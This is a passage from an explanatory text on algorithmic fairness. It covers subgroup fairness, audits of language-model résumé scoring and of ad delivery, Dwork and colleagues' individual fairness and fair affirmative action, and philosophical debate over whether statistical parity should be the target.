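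The extra fairness often came with a tolerable rise in errors. On the crime data, the subgroup method cut the unfairness score from 0.026 to below 0.005, while errors rose from 12 to 16 per cent. On the student data, it removed all the unfairness it could detect and raised errors by 2 percentage points, whereas training on single attributes raised them by more than 3 points and still left some subgroup unfairness. However, there were only 396 students, and the researchers measured every result on the data they had used for training, so they did not test whether the systems would be as fair to new people.

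They also checked the Auditor itself by limiting the protected attributes in the crime data to the percentages of white and black residents and examining 400 groups one by one. At the start, 61 per cent of these groups had unfairness scores above 0.02, and the system wrongly labelled mostly white communities as high-crime more often than mostly black ones. By round 7 the pattern had reversed, and by round 13 it had reversed again. After about 1,300 rounds, every score was below 0.0028. A developer who stopped at round 7 would have corrected the original problem but shifted the unfairness to mostly black communities.

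Kearns and colleagues note that Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues independently applied the same idea to calibration. The resulting requirement, multicalibration, is that predicted chances of success be accurate within every group in a large collection.

Multicalibration can expose mistakes that ordinary calibration misses. In the engineering example, a score that gives every member of S a 50 per cent chance of being strong is calibrated but useless. It fails multicalibration if the collection of subgroups includes the engineers in S and the economists in S, because 70 per cent of the engineers are strong but only 30 per cent of the economists are. Multicalibration does not produce parity, though, because subgroups can have different base rates.

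### Language models that score résumés

Recent studies of hiring software show why race and sex need to be examined together. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned work experience, education and skills, and with names that suggested a race and sex. Five language models then scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

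The researchers summarised their results in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). All five models gave women higher scores than men, and most gave black men lower scores than white men with the same qualifications. The table shows the results from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for each group relative to white men. The last column assumes that an employer advances the roughly 35 per cent of applicants who score at least 80.

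| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

An audit by race alone would show little of the penalty for black men. If the four groups are the same size, black candidates score on average only about 0.07 points below white candidates, because the higher scores of black women nearly cancel the lower scores of black men.

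These differences are small. The impact ratio between black men and black women is about 0.92, so the model would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. An employer would need about 1,800 applicants in each group for the gap to exceed its margin of error. Experiments with invented résumés can detect such differences because researchers can generate as many résumés as they need. The researchers estimate that the gap could still affect about 150,000 black men in the United States, even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs.

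Other studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) measured how closely language models matched résumés to job descriptions across more than three million comparisons. The models generally preferred white and male names, and résumés with black male names did especially badly. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect this comes from the later stage of training, in which developers try to correct biases.

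In the largest recent comparison, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back candidates for about 6,000 real job postings, using pairs of profiles that differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the newer models, released up to April 2026, significantly favoured white candidates or men. Most favoured black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

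GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The two teams also used different résumés and instructions, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. An employer can't assume that a published audit's results apply to its own use of the same model.

Gao and colleagues report results by race and by sex separately, so an overall advantage for black candidates could hide a disadvantage for black men if black women gain more than black men lose. To rule this out, an auditor needs the selection rates for all four combinations of race and sex, measured with the employer's own instructions to the model.

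### Who sees which advertisement

Advertising platforms can produce a similar pattern when they choose which advertisement each person sees. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, lists several audits in which advertisers used neutral targeting. In one, by researchers at Upturn and Northeastern University, Meta showed advertisements for lumber industry jobs to an audience that was 72 per cent white and 90 per cent male. With identical targeting, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 per cent black.

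Such figures do not break down the audience by race and gender together. Women made up only 10 per cent of the lumber audience, so black women's share could have been anywhere between almost zero and 10 per cent. Advertising jobs online does not always produce a gender skew. When researchers at the University of Southern California placed the same job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn, they found a significant gender skew only on Facebook.

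According to Brody, Meta responds to such findings by saying that it shows people the advertisements most relevant to them and that any discrepancies even out at scale. But a balanced total can hide large differences in what people see. Suppose 20 per cent of black users and 20 per cent of white users see an advertisement for a college. Among black users, 15 per cent see one for a for-profit college and 5 per cent see one for a public college, while among white users the figures are reversed. The gap is zero if the auditor counts all college advertisements together, but the total variation distance is 10 percentage points if the auditor counts the two kinds of college as separate outcomes.

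Brody reports that Princeton researchers found in 2024 that Meta's system disproportionately showed advertisements for for-profit colleges to black users and advertisements for public colleges to white users. The system that Meta built under its settlement with the Justice Department does not address this skew, because it covers housing, employment and credit, but not education, health care or insurance. Even where it applies, it adjusts who sees an advertisement, so it would not stop a lender from offering worse terms to people who click.

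In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta over education advertising in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges racial discrimination in access to higher education opportunities on Facebook and Instagram. On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case, according to ECBAWM (2025), one of the law firms representing the centre.

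That ruling means that Meta's alleged conduct would break the law if proven, but it does not establish that the conduct occurred. Brody, who used to lead the legal team behind the case, said in November 2025 that it was pending. He argues that averages are no defence and cites a 1950 Supreme Court decision about segregation on railways. The court held that a passenger who was refused service had a complaint even if "on the average, persons like him are served".

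### Demanding parity for more groups

The obvious fix is to require parity for the parts of S as well. This is easy for race and sex in the running example. The employer interviews 20 men and 20 women from S, and 80 men and 80 women from outside it, so all four groups have an interview rate of 20 per cent. S has enough strong candidates to fill its 40 places, so the employer loses little.

Each further yes/no attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten attributes give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, more than the 1,000 applicants, so at least 24 combinations are empty. Many others will contain only one person, and the selection rate in those groups can only be 0 or 100 per cent. The employer could select exactly 20 per cent of a group only if its size were a multiple of five.

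Broader groups avoid this problem, but testing many of them produces false alarms. Even if the employer had chosen its interviewees by lottery, an auditor who tested 1,000 groups at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would expect about 50 false alarms. Kearns and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method that searched all possible subgroups. An auditor can reduce the risk of false alarms by searching for badly treated groups in half of the data and testing only those groups in the other half.

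Kearns and colleagues also show that, if the auditor uses their weighted measure, the amount of data needed grows with the number of attributes rather than the number of groups. This makes large searches feasible, but only because the measure gives little weight to small groups, so it offers little protection to the 50 people with AIDS in the earlier example.

Even unlimited data would not make it sensible to demand parity for every subset. Let p be one applicant's chance of an interview and P the sum of all 1,000 applicants' chances. That applicant is also a subset with one member, so exact parity requires

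p = (P − p) / 999

which gives p = P/1,000. The same argument applies to every applicant, so everyone must have the same chance. With 200 interviews this is 20 per cent, and the employer is back to a lottery that does nothing to find strong candidates. Allowing a gap of 5 points for each subset would barely help, because everyone's chance would still have to lie between 15 and 25 per cent.

The requirement fails because some subsets should have different selection rates. An employer, for example, is trying to select strong candidates more often than others. Someone therefore has to decide which groups deserve parity. Kearns and colleagues restrict the choice to groups that can be defined simply in terms of protected attributes. That excludes strong candidates but leaves open which attributes to protect. The people with AIDS would count as a group only if AIDS were one of those attributes.

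For a single hiring round with 1,000 applicants, three yes/no attributes are probably about the limit. If membership in S is one of them, the four groups within S will average 50 people each, and the four outside it will average 200. The auditor should choose the attributes before looking at the results, prioritizing combinations that earlier audits found at a disadvantage. Two applicants with the same protected attributes could still be treated very differently, which is why Dwork and colleagues preferred a rule that similar individuals be treated similarly to a longer list of groups.

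## Adding a rule that similar people be treated alike

To apply such a rule, someone has to decide how alike any two people are. Dwork and colleagues assume a similarity metric, a function that gives each pair of people a distance for a particular task. Two people at distance 0 are interchangeable for the task, while a system may treat two people at distance 1 completely differently. Two people with the same credit history may be close together for a lender but far apart for an employer.

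The rule itself is the Lipschitz condition, a name mathematicians use for functions that never change too quickly. Two people's chances of each outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them. For a yes/no decision, where p(x) is person x's chance of acceptance, this means that for every pair

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

With more than two outcomes, the left-hand side becomes the total variation distance, now between two people instead of two groups.

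The condition applies to applicants' chances of an interview because a firm cut-off would break it. An applicant just above the cut-off is certain to get one and an applicant just below it has no chance, although the two are nearly identical. A system that meets the condition therefore has to decide partly by lottery. Two identical applicants will have the same chance, but one may get an interview and the other may not.

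Many rules meet the condition, including a lottery with equal chances for everyone. Dwork and colleagues choose the one with the lowest average loss for the vendor. Finding it means solving a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimize and the constraints are simple sums. Computers solve such problems efficiently. With 1,000 people, the condition must hold for 499,500 pairs.

Suppose a lender can offer its better credit card to 572 of 1,000 people, and credit scores have only two levels, with 620 people at the high level. The metric assigns a distance of 0 between people at the same level and 0.6 between people at different levels. Without the condition that similar people be treated alike, the lender would offer the better card only to high scorers, giving each a 92 per cent chance and low scorers none. The condition limits the difference to 60 percentage points, so the lender's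 best permitted rule gives high scorers an 80 per cent chance and low scorers a 20 per cent chance.

The condition is weak when a system accepts few people. If only 5 per cent of people see an advertisement, a distance of 0.05 lets the advertiser exclude someone altogether. Dwork and colleagues offer a second version that limits the ratio of two people's chances to e^d, where d is their distance. At distance 0.1, if one person has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the advertisement, the other must have at least a 4.5 per cent chance. This version is stricter and can lead to more error. Dwork and colleagues prove that for some populations the average error of any rule that meets it must grow with the number of independent ways in which people differ.

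### Which of the three failures it prevents

Dwork and colleagues say that the condition prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy because it forbids arbitrary distinctions between members of S. Suppose the employer's metric puts all strong candidates at distance 0 from one another. An employer that interviews 160 strong candidates outside S and 40 weak ones in S breaks the condition, because strong candidates have a 40 per cent chance of an interview outside S and none inside it. The careless employer, which picks at random in S but interviews only strong candidates elsewhere, also breaks it, because a strong candidate has a 20 per cent chance in S and a 40 per cent chance outside it.

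However, the condition would allow an employer to prefer weak candidates to strong ones, provided it did so in both groups. The protection comes from the employer's own interest, since it can only build a bad record for S by also choosing badly among everyone else. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes a different definition, under which a system may not favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one.

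Whether the condition prevents reduced utility depends on the metric. In the engineering example, the employer gives every economist a 40 per cent chance and every engineer none. If similarity is based on field, this rule passes because it treats similar people identically. If similarity is based on talent, the rule fails because strong candidates have a 12 per cent chance in S and a 28 per cent chance outside it. A useful metric would have to place an engineer from S close to an economist from outside S, so whoever designs it must already know what the employer missed.

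Subset targeting is limited by the metric in the same way. If the metric does not depend on where people live, an employer cannot exclude the half of S that lives across the river. If the metric counts people with AIDS as different from other people with HIV, an advertiser can still single out those with AIDS. Dwork and colleagues left open whether a suitable metric would protect sensitive information better than parity does.

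The condition still holds after later processing. If a second firm sees only the category that the network assigned to each person, nothing it does with those categories can make two people's chances of an outcome differ by more than the distance between them. As with parity, this protection ends once the firm also sees who clicks.

### How large a parity gap can remain

A rule that treats similar people alike may or may not produce parity. In the lender example, suppose 200 of the 1,000 people belong to S. High scorers make up 30 per cent of S and 70 per cent of everyone else. With chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the rates for the better card are

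S: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38 per cent

Everyone else: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent

The parity gap is 24 points, although the lender treats everyone with the same score identically.

Dwork and colleagues show how to predict the largest possible gap from the metric alone. They use the Earthmover distance, which is the smallest total distance people must be moved to make one group's distribution match another's, counting each group as one unit. For S to have the same distribution as everyone else, 40 per cent of its members must move from the low level to the high one, a distance of 0.6. The Earthmover distance is therefore 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24.

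Dwork and colleagues state in Theorem 3.3 that no rule meeting the Lipschitz condition can have a parity gap larger than the Earthmover distance between the two groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule meeting the condition has a gap equal to that distance, as the lender's rule does.

The first half follows from pairing people in S with people outside it so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Partners' chances differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by at most the average distance. The second half holds because finding this smallest average distance and finding the rule with the largest gap are two forms of one linear program, and by a standard result they have the same answer. The limit of 1 is needed because chances cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points. If the two score levels were 2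 apart, the Earthmover distance would be 0.8, but even a lender that accepted every high scorer and no low scorer would have a gap of only 40 points.

An auditor who has an agreed metric can do this calculation before anyone builds a system. If the Earthmover distance between S and everyone else is 0.02, any rule that meets the condition will come within 2 percentage points of parity. The auditor can repeat the calculation for a part of S, such as the half across the river, to find the limit on how far a vendor could target it. A large distance is less informative, because the condition then permits a large gap but does not require one. A lottery, for example, would still produce parity.

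### Fair affirmative action

When the groups are far apart under the metric, the lender cannot have both parity and the Lipschitz condition without giving up most of its freedom to choose. Let h and l be the chances of high and low scorers. Parity requires

0.3h + 0.7l = 0.7h + 0.3l

which is true only if h = l. Everyone must then have the same chance. A tolerance of 5 points would help only slightly, because h and l could then differ by at most 12.5 points.

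Keeping the similarity condition without parity is also dangerous. The hostile loan message reached 90 per cent of S but only 10 per cent of everyone else. It would still meet the condition if it went to all the low scorers and the metric put them far from the high scorers. If S is a tenth of the population, half of the message's audience belongs to S, so the audience even looks balanced.

Dwork and colleagues therefore propose to guarantee parity, to keep the rule that similar people be treated alike within each group, and to relax it between groups as little as possible. They first match each member of S with one or more people outside S. The matches must cover the outside group evenly, similar members of S must get similar matches, and the average distance between matched people must be as small as possible. The linear program then chooses how to treat the people outside S so as to minimize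 the vendor's loss, including the loss on their matches in S. Each member of S receives the same treatment as their match, or an average of their matches' treatments if there are several.

In the lender example, high scorers in S match with high scorers outside it. Low scorers are 70 per cent of S but only 30 per cent of everyone else, so four in seven of them must match with high scorers. Because the low scorers in S are identical under the metric, each gets the same mixture of the two treatments:

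3/7 × 0.2 + 4/7 × 0.8 = 0.543

The table compares this result with the lender's original rule and with a cruder way of reaching parity.

| | Lipschitz condition only | Fair affirmative action | Parity without matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers in S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Low scorers in S | 0.2 | 0.543 | 0.8 |
| High scorers outside S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Low scorers outside S | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
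| Rate for S | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Rate for everyone else | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The last column shows why the matching is necessary. If a lender had to meet parity but had to treat similar people alike only within each group, it could give the better card mainly to low scorers in S. Their defaults would build a bad record for the group. Matching prevents this by tying high scorers in S to high scorers elsewhere, so the lender could favor low scorers in S only by also favoring them outside S.

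The method disadvantages low scorers outside S, who have a 20 per cent chance of the better card, while people in S with the same score have a 54 per cent chance. This breaks the condition by 34 points for the 70 per cent of S with low scores. The condition holds for the rest of S, so the average breach is 0.24. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average breach can never exceed the average distance in the matching, which is also 0.24 here. Whether a lender may lawfully treat two people with the same score differently is a separate question.

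This method also requires the lender to make 620 of the better offers instead of 572. If it can make only 572, it has to lower everyone's chances. The best version with 572 offers gives high scorers in both groups a 75 per cent chance, low scorers in S 49 per cent and low scorers outside S 15 per cent. Both groups' overall rates are then 57 per cent, and high scorers in S are slightly worse off than they were without parity.

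Dwork and colleagues mention a variant in which the vendor has no say in how the system treats S, which would suit a vendor that knows little about the group. They leave open how to extend the method to several protected groups that overlap, as race and sex do.

### Who sets the metric

The condition depends on somebody supplying the distances between people. If every distance were 1, it would permit anything, and if every distance were 0, it would require giving everyone the same chance of each outcome. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to a metric for these distances is among the hardest parts of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They point out that lenders already use something similar when they rely on credit scores, as do colleges when they combine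 test results with grades.

Fifteen years later, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) report in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that individual fairness is still less common in real systems than group measures. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying a metric for how similar two people are. An auditor can test statistical parity without such a metric, using only outcomes and group membership.

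Asking experts to judge each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 applicants is impractical, so researchers have tried to learn the metric from fewer judgements. Dwork and colleagues suggested that software could estimate distances within each group, leaving people to make the harder comparisons between groups. Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions about a sample of people, then extending the answers to people the arbiter has never seen. The method assumes that the arbiter knows the field well and has no explicit biases, but the arbiter could still pass unconscious biases on to the metric.

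*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) tests the idea on people's judgements about which defendants were likely to reoffend. The researchers assumed that these judgements contain an implicit standard of fairness and compared several algorithms for learning it. An algorithm that closely matched the judgements would have captured that standard, but the standard itself could still be unfair.

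Some methods don't require anyone to state distances. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes earlier methods that need only an "oracle", someone or something that can detect when a system has treated two similar people too differently. This is more realistic for an employer, whose reviewers may not be able to say that two applicants are 0.15 apart but can look at an interviewed applicant and a rejected one and say that the difference in treatment makes no sense.

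A metric can also be biased. Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that individual fairness on its own may perpetuate existing inequality if the metric reflects it. Suppose the lender's scores underrate members of S, 70 per cent of whom are really as creditworthy as high scorers elsewhere. The metric then puts many good borrowers in S at distance 0 from bad ones, and the Lipschitz condition requires the lender to treat them alike.

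One answer is to adjust the metric. In an example from Binns, a college concludes that disadvantage lowers one group's scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by 100 points on average. It then treats an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600. Dwork and colleagues had allowed for such adjustments. They suggest looking for the metric closest to the original under which the two groups have a small Earthmover distance. Under that metric, the Lipschitz condition would bring the system close to parity without any special treatment for S.

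An average adjustment is only roughly right for individuals. It gives the same 100 points to an applicant who faced no disadvantage and to one who lost 200 points. The lender has the same problem. If four in seven low scorers in S are really good borrowers, fair affirmative action raises S to the correct overall rate, but it gives every low scorer in S a 54 per cent chance of a loan, when the good borrowers should have an 80 per cent chance and the bad ones 20 per cent.

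Even with an agreed metric, the auditor has to choose how to measure compliance. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, divide the difference in treatment by the distance for each pair of people. Strictly, the largest ratio should be at most 1, but they use the 99th percentile instead because it is more stable. With 1,000 applicants, that ignores the nearly 5,000 pairs with the highest ratios. Each applicant belongs to 999 pairs, so an employer could treat five people however it liked without affecting the measure. An auditor who uses the percentile should therefore check the worst pairs separately.

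### Choosing the best people within each group

If the problem with parity is that it doesn't determine whom to select, a simpler remedy may be to require parity and then select as well as possible within each group. Xu and Strohmer (2022) argue in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* that this mitigates reduced utility and the self-fulfilling prophecy, but they don't claim that it mitigates subset targeting.

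Their method changes people's predicted scores as little as possible while giving every group the same distribution of scores. Suppose one group has two members with predicted scores of 1 and 4, and another has two with scores of 2 and 3. The method pairs the lower scorers and gives both 1.5, then pairs the higher scorers and gives both 3.5. The groups now have identical scores, and each group keeps its original order. With this method, an admissions system that used only a test score would admit the same percentage of each racial group, taking the top scorers from each. A college that found the loss of accuracy too great could move each score only part of the way to its new value.

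Maximising accuracy in every group guards well against careless selection, because a system that does so cannot pick at random in one of them. It guards less well against a hostile vendor, which does not want to maximise accuracy in group S. Dwork and colleagues deal with that vendor by not letting it make the decision.

Xu and Strohmer only partly answer the objection that parity reduces utility. They take reduced utility to mean mainly the accuracy lost by imposing parity, and their method minimizes that loss. Like separate cut-offs, the method fails in the engineering example because it keeps the employer's mistaken ranking within S. A prediction model that used membership in S, and had enough results from the group, would learn to rank its engineers first, but an employer that has interviewed only economists from S doesn't have those results.

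Subset targeting can get worse. An advertiser that wants to reach people with AIDS gains most by showing them its advertisement first, then using the rest of the quota for people with HIV on as few others as possible. Dwork and colleagues say this harm is to be expected when the advertiser maximises its utility under parity.

Xu and Strohmer's method also differs in treating people as similar if they have the same rank within their own group, while individual fairness usually compares people across the whole population. In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, they prove that if the original predictions don't already satisfy parity, and the method covers every score in every group, the adjusted predictions cannot meet the Lipschitz condition. The method has to give two people with the same original score different results because they belong to different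 groups. The distance between them is 0, so the condition requires identical results no matter how the distances are scaled. Adding the same random noise for both groups doesn't help.

A looser rule requires only that people within a distance ε of each other get results within δ of each other, so identical people may get slightly different results. Xu and Strohmer show that the parity method is compatible with this rule if it changes nobody's prediction by more than (δ − ε)/2. For example, suppose a college predicts students' grade averages and parity moves no prediction by more than 0.15. Students whose original predictions were within 0.1 of each other will then end up within 0.4, and the college has to decide whether that is close enough.

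### Methods that combine the two, and whether they conflict

Many newer methods treat the conflict as a trade-off. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a common approach in which a system learns to minimise its prediction errors plus two penalties, one for differences between groups and one for differences between similar people. A developer sets the weight of each penalty and can plot how different weights affect the errors and both kinds of difference, but the plot does not show which balance is right.

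Pérez-Peralta and colleagues instead link similar people in a network and let the predictions of linked people move towards each other. To reduce group differences as well, they add an artificial member to represent each group, link it to everyone in the group, and link the representatives together. They report satisfactory results on standard test data. But they measured the distance between people with an ordinary geometric formula, chosen for simplicity, and they call the choice of distance "hardly trivial".

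*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) also uses lotteries to treat similar people similarly, and then adds parity by finding a separate rule for each group. Requiring exact parity can leave the problem with no solution, so the method has a setting for how strictly to enforce it.

Binns thinks that research of this kind often starts from the misconception that the two kinds of fairness express conflicting principles. In his view, they appear to conflict because of unstated assumptions, and a dispute between "group" and "individual" fairness is usually about what caused a gap between groups. A college that attributes a gap in test scores to discrimination can justify parity, or it can adjust the metric and reach much the same result through individual fairness. If it instead attributes the gap to applicants' free choices, it has no such reason to do either.

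Binns also questions whether individual fairness is about individuals. It gives everyone with the same recorded features the same chance, whatever else is true of them, so it still judges people by generalising from others like them. In that sense it is a form of group fairness with very small groups. Someone who believes that each case should be judged on its own merits will object to both individual and group fairness.

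This argument is persuasive about principles, but it does not remove the practical conflict. Once a metric is fixed, the lender in the example must still choose between a 24-point gap, unequal treatment of people with the same score, and something close to a lottery. Under the Earthmover theorem, accepting the metric means accepting that the groups differ by 0.24 in ways that matter for lending. Someone who insists on parity without treating similar people differently must argue that the true distance between the groups is zero.

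## Deciding whether parity should be the target

The question of whether two groups are equal for the purpose of a decision is partly factual and partly moral. An employer may find that fewer members of S pass its test and still think it wrong to hold the result against them. People who disagree about parity mostly disagree about how much to trust such results, and about who should bear the burden if the results reflect past unfairness.

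### The case for parity

An auditor can check parity knowing only each person's group and the decision they received. Most rival criteria also require a record of who deserved the favourable decision. That record may take years to arrive. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to pick applicants who will repay a mortgage on time, for instance within ten years. A regulator testing the bank for equalised odds would have to wait a decade. An employer learns sooner how its recruits perform, but its managers' reviews may reflect the same bias the auditor suspects in its hiring. An outsider can compare selection rates without seeing those reviews or the employer's software.

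The moral argument for parity is that it can correct an unjust pattern that other criteria would reproduce. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped school-leaving exams in England, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, describe how the algorithm fitted grades to each school's past results. Strong students at schools with weak results, who were disproportionately poorer or from ethnic minorities, got lower marks than they deserved. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. That removed the technical fault, but the schools' past results also reflected unequal access to tutoring, money and good teaching.

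Wachter and colleagues classify fairness measures by how they handle bias that already exists in the data. They recommend "bias transforming" measures over "bias preserving" ones because, in their reading, European equality law is meant to level the playing field as well as prevent new discrimination. To see the difference, suppose an employer has rated 30 per cent of S and 50 per cent of everyone else as strong, partly because past managers were prejudiced. A system that selects exactly the people rated as strong makes no errors when judged against those ratings, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, but it fails parity because the two groups' selection rates differ by 20 percentage points.

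Some defenders of parity would object to that gap even if the records were accurate. If earlier mistreatment left some people less qualified, a decision maker who rejects them for being less qualified gives them a worse outcome because they were already harmed. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, calls this "compounding injustice". On this view, a decision maker may have to discount a real difference in qualifications and accept less accurate predictions.

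### Answers to the standard objections

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two standard objections to parity: it is not meritocratic, and it reduces efficiency. Dwork and colleagues objected that parity permits careless or hostile selection. Hardt and colleagues made the same objection and also argued that parity rules out a perfect predictor. In *Group Fairness* (2021), Räz re-examined the arguments in the Dwork and Hardt papers and found the case against parity "rather weak". He also argued that parity has a distinctive role in fairness, and discussed how to balance it against other considerations.

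The objection about careless selection shows that parity is not sufficient, but parity could still be necessary. Equalised odds is not sufficient either, because it too allows an employer to take all 40 interviewees from one half of S. But equal opportunity stops an employer from choosing weak candidates in S and strong ones elsewhere. Parity alone doesn't prevent this, so a defender of parity has to add something to it.

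Parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the outcome is more common in one group than another. This is a good argument against parity only if the predicted outcome is a fair basis for the decision. A system that predicted exactly which recruits a prejudiced manager would promote would be accurate but unfair. This objection to the argument fails where the outcome is hard to dispute, such as whether a patient has a disease.

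Merit is also less definite than it sounds. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that an employer could look for people who will accept low pay. It could then give equal treatment to applicants who would accept the same pay, but few people would call that a meritocracy. Applicants can also be compared by how much they need the job or would gain from it. Even so, most patients want a hospital to choose surgeons for their skill, and parity doesn't account for skill. It doesn't account for need either, so it would require treating a sick group and a healthy group at the same rate.

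The amount of efficiency lost to parity varies widely with the number of places and the quality of the records, as the studies of lending and detention showed. Hertweck and colleagues argue that we should expect a genuine principle of fairness to conflict with maximum utility sometimes. A defender of parity can accept the lost efficiency, but should be able to identify who bears the loss.

A harder question is why an employer should have to correct an injustice it didn't cause. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a narrow view of equal opportunity, on which an employer must treat people alike if they are alike now and isn't to blame if hiring rates then differ between groups. On a broad view, society should let people of similar ability and ambition achieve similar success. An employer could support that aim and still think that schools and governments should be responsible for it. Requiring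 parity of the employer depends on an intermediate view, on which the employer should treat some people who now look different as if they were alike, because the difference comes from past injustice or misfortune.

### Whether the recorded difference is real

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision maker wants to know from what it can measure. An employer may want to know how well applicants understand the job, but see only their years of experience. A college may look for perseverance, but have to rely on a questionnaire. Whether parity is fair depends on an assumption about how the measurements relate to the qualities they stand in for.

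One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between any two people's records differs from the true distance between them by no more than a small amount, such as 0.01. If two applicants are truly 0.05 apart, their records are at most 0.06 apart, so a rule that treats similar records similarly will also treat similar people similarly. Without this assumption, two equally good applicants may have very different records, and Friedler and colleagues show that fairness to individuals can no longer be guaranteed.

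The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar ability for the task. Any difference in their records would then come from flawed measurement, and parity keeps that flaw from affecting the decisions.

Suppose the employer's test marks 60 of the 200 people in S and 400 of the 800 others as strong, and the employer has 460 interviews. Someone who trusts the test would interview those 460 people. Parity would give 92 interviews to S and 368 to the others, so if the test is right, the employer would turn away 32 strong candidates to see 32 weak ones. Someone who believes the groups are equal would say that S has 100 strong candidates and the test missed 40 of them. On that view, S has a fifth of the 500 strong candidates and should get a fifth of the 460 interviews, which is 92.

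The test results fit both accounts equally well, so the employer needs other evidence to settle the dispute, such as interviews with a random sample of the people who failed. It may find that neither assumption is right. If the test missed 20 strong members of S, the group has 80, and a fair share of the interviews would be about 77. The test would then be biased against S, and parity would overcorrect for that bias.

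### Unfair measurements and unfair lives

Hertweck and colleagues find "we're all equal" ambiguous, because two groups may be born with the same potential but differ in ability by the time they apply for a job. For example, members of a poorer group may have to take odd jobs while others can afford unpaid internships. An accurate test will then show a real difference in ability. Hertweck and colleagues call the influences that turn equal potential into unequal ability "life's bias", and distinguish them from measurement errors.

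In an example from Binns, women have repaid loans less often than men, according to lenders' records. The records may be misleading because lenders gave men more time before recording a missed payment. Or they may be accurate because women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. An individual woman controls neither the lender's leniency nor the social conditions that make her more likely to raise children alone. If it is unfair to penalise people for things outside their control, both explanations seem to count in favour of parity.

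This suggests the rule that Hertweck and colleagues consider natural: parity is due if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or the groups' life chances are unjustly unequal.

The word "unjustly" leaves room for disagreement. Some philosophers hold that any inequality people aren't responsible for is unjust. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent, if social class doesn't influence them and they benefit the worst off. Others see nothing unjust in the advantage children gain from bedtime stories, even if parents in some cultures read more of them. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a hiring gap and still disagree about whether justice requires parity.

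### Two counterexamples to the natural rule

Hertweck and colleagues then argue that the rule is wrong in both directions. They imagine a severe congenital disorder that is equally likely in every group unless the mother breathes certain pollutants. Discrimination has left one group poor and living near the factories that emit these pollutants. Treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly who needs it.

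Suppose the disorder would affect 40 in 1,000 children in the poorer group and 10 in 1,000 in the other. If doctors treated only those children, the treatment rates would be 4 and 1 per cent. To equalise the rates, they would have to leave 30 affected children in the poorer group untreated, treat 30 healthy children in the other group and give them migraines, or do some of each. The natural rule calls for parity here, because the groups had equal potential and the difference is unjust, yet parity only does harm. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this is not only a point about total welfare, since under accurate treatment no individual has any reason to want a different decision.

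One could object that the treatment, unlike a job or a loan, harms most people. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a place at too demanding a university can also harm the student who gets it. That is true, but most rejected applicants would still prefer to be accepted. The example refutes the natural rule as a universal principle but has little bearing on hiring, where some people will have a complaint whatever the employer does.

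In the other counterexample, parity seems to be required even though nobody has suffered an injustice. After a flood, drones search for survivors in a crowded city and its suburbs. One group lives mainly in the city and the other mainly in the suburbs, because people mildly prefer neighbours from their own group. Suppose 500 people are in danger in each place, and each flight rescues ten people in the city or one in the suburbs. If all 22 available flights go to the city, they save 220 people there and nobody in the suburbs. Equal rescue rates would require 20 flights to the suburbs and two to the city, and would save 40 people in total.

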